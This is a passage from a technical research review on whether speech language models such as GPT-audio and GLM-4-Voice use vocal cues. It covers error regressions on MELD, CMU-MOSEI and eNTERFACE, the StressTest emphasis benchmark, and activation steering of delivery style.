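| MELD | 1.11 (1.00–1.24) | 1.15 (1.04–1.28) |

These effects are modest. An odds ratio of 1.15 would raise an error rate of 42 percent, roughly GPT-audio's rate on MELD, to about 45 percent.

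Jing and Laban conclude that the errors come from combining two channels that disagree. The transcript-only results don't fit this well. On CMU-MOSEI, incongruence raised the odds of an error just as much when GPT-audio received only the transcript. The voice couldn't have misled it there, so a high incongruence score must also pick out clips that are hard for another reason, such as words that point away from the correct label. The difference between the two columns isn't statistically significant on MELD or CMU-MOSEI.

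eNTERFACE gives the best support for their conclusion, because incongruence went with more errors only when the recording was included. But that result depends on the details of the regression. With fewer controls, the penalty disappeared on eNTERFACE and wasn't significant on MELD, whether the voice ratings came from the original model or from a WavLM model. On CMU-MOSEI, both versions gave a clear effect. The results also come mainly from one system. Qwen2.5-Omni had a similar odds ratio on MELD (1.14), but its interval included 1, and neither it nor GLM-4-Voice showed any effect on CMU-MOSEI.

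The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on the six ratings from eNTERFACE. These reached 85 to 96 percent accuracy and did better on incongruent clips than on congruent ones. Jing and Laban therefore suggest that the systems' errors come from how the systems combine the evidence. However, each eNTERFACE sentence belongs to one emotion, and a probe on the transcripts alone had an F1 of 1.00. A classifier trained on the ratings can learn to recognise the sentences from their word scores, as Atmaja and Sasou's network did with Japanese tweets, so its high accuracy on incongruent clips may have little to do with the voice.

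Comparing accuracy with and without the recording shows more directly whether a system benefits from the voice. The systems received either a minimal prompt or a longer one that listed cues for each emotion and included instructions for handling conflicts. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with the transcript alone and then with the recording added.

| System and corpus | Minimal prompt | Longer prompt |
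|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio, eNTERFACE | 84.7 → 87.3 | 81.4 → 90.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, eNTERFACE | 76.7 → 70.0 | 63.3 → 63.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice, eNTERFACE | 68.6 → 62.7 | 72.9 → 72.0 |
| GPT-audio, MELD | 59.7 → 58.0 | 60.6 → 54.0 |

The eNTERFACE scores come from about a tenth of the dataset's 1,287 clips, so gaps of two or three points amount to a few clips. GPT-audio's 9.3-point gain with the longer prompt is large enough to suggest that the system used the voice. On MELD, however, it did worse with the recording than without.

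Adding the recording changed 34 to 38 percent of GLM-4-Voice's answers on eNTERFACE, so the system used the voice in the causal sense, but the answers did not become more accurate. A test of use should therefore measure both whether the output depends on the voice and whether the voice makes it more accurate.

### Detecting emphasis and understanding it

Tests of emphasis can separate detecting how something is said from inferring what that implies, while a single emotion score combines the two. A system may detect which word is stressed without inferring what the stress implies.

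The StressTest benchmark has human recordings of the same text with different emphasis. In the detection task, a system identifies the stressed words. In the reasoning task, it chooses which of two meanings the speaker intends, which the words alone can't settle. Leading speech language models did poorly on the reasoning task, even though an emphasis classifier can detect stressed words from speech features.

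To test whether training could fix this, the benchmark's creators generated Stress-17k, a synthetic training set in which the emphasis changes what a sentence implies. A speech language model fine-tuned on it clearly outperformed existing models on both tasks when tested on real recordings, but still did worse than human listeners.

This result suggests that at least part of the problem was a lack of suitable training, not a lack of information in the encoder's output. It also limits what one can infer from zero-shot tests like those of Waheed and colleagues, since a system may fail to use information only because it was never trained to. It would be useful to also give the language model a transcript with the stressed word marked. If it then chose the right meaning, its earlier mistakes would come from not detecting the emphasis. If it still failed, the problem would be inferring what the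 emphasis implies.

### Changing the representation directly

All the tests so far change the input or the question. A stricter test changes the vectors inside the system and checks whether the output changes in the expected way. In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues tried this with GLM-4-Voice, after finding directions for different deliveries by subtracting each sentence's mean vector. They added such a direction while the model was generating speech:

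$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *h* is an internal vector, *v* is the direction for a delivery such as whispering, and α sets the strength of the change. If the model uses this direction to control its delivery, the speech should sound more like the requested style.

Speech steered with the delivery directions won 55.4 percent of comparisons against speech produced by a written request alone, and speech steered with random directions won 56.0 percent. Some attributes responded to their directions, but overall the directions that identified a delivery were no better at producing it than random ones.

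A probe can read a property perfectly and still find a direction that doesn't work for steering. Suppose one entry of a vector is *x*₁ = *s* + *n*, where *s* is the anger in the voice and *n* is background noise, and another entry is *x*₂ = *n*. A linear probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the anger exactly, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. But a change in anger affects only *x*₁, so the direction that represents more anger is (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to the vector would also lower *x*₂.

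The ParaGeo directions came from averages, which avoids this problem. In this example, the difference between the average angry vector and the average calm vector would be (*s*, 0), which points in the right direction. But an average also picks up anything else that varies with delivery. If whispered clips are longer, the whispering direction will partly represent length.

The steering may also have failed because the directions came from vectors that GLM-4-Voice computed while processing finished recordings, with an instruction to attend to the delivery. The model may represent a whisper it is about to produce differently from one in its input. The strength of the change, α, also matters, since a small α may have no effect and a large one may damage the speech. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a property, but it does show that a direction may not control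 a delivery even if it identifies that delivery better than chance.

The opposite test would be to remove the delivery directions while the system processes a recording and then ask it about the speaker's emotion. If its accuracy fell further than after removing the same number of random directions, that would be good evidence that its answers depend on the delivery directions. Researchers could run the same test on an encoder such as HuBERT by connecting it to a trained emotion classifier or a language model. They could also ask the system to transcribe the speech, which should still work after the removal if the effect is specific to delivery.
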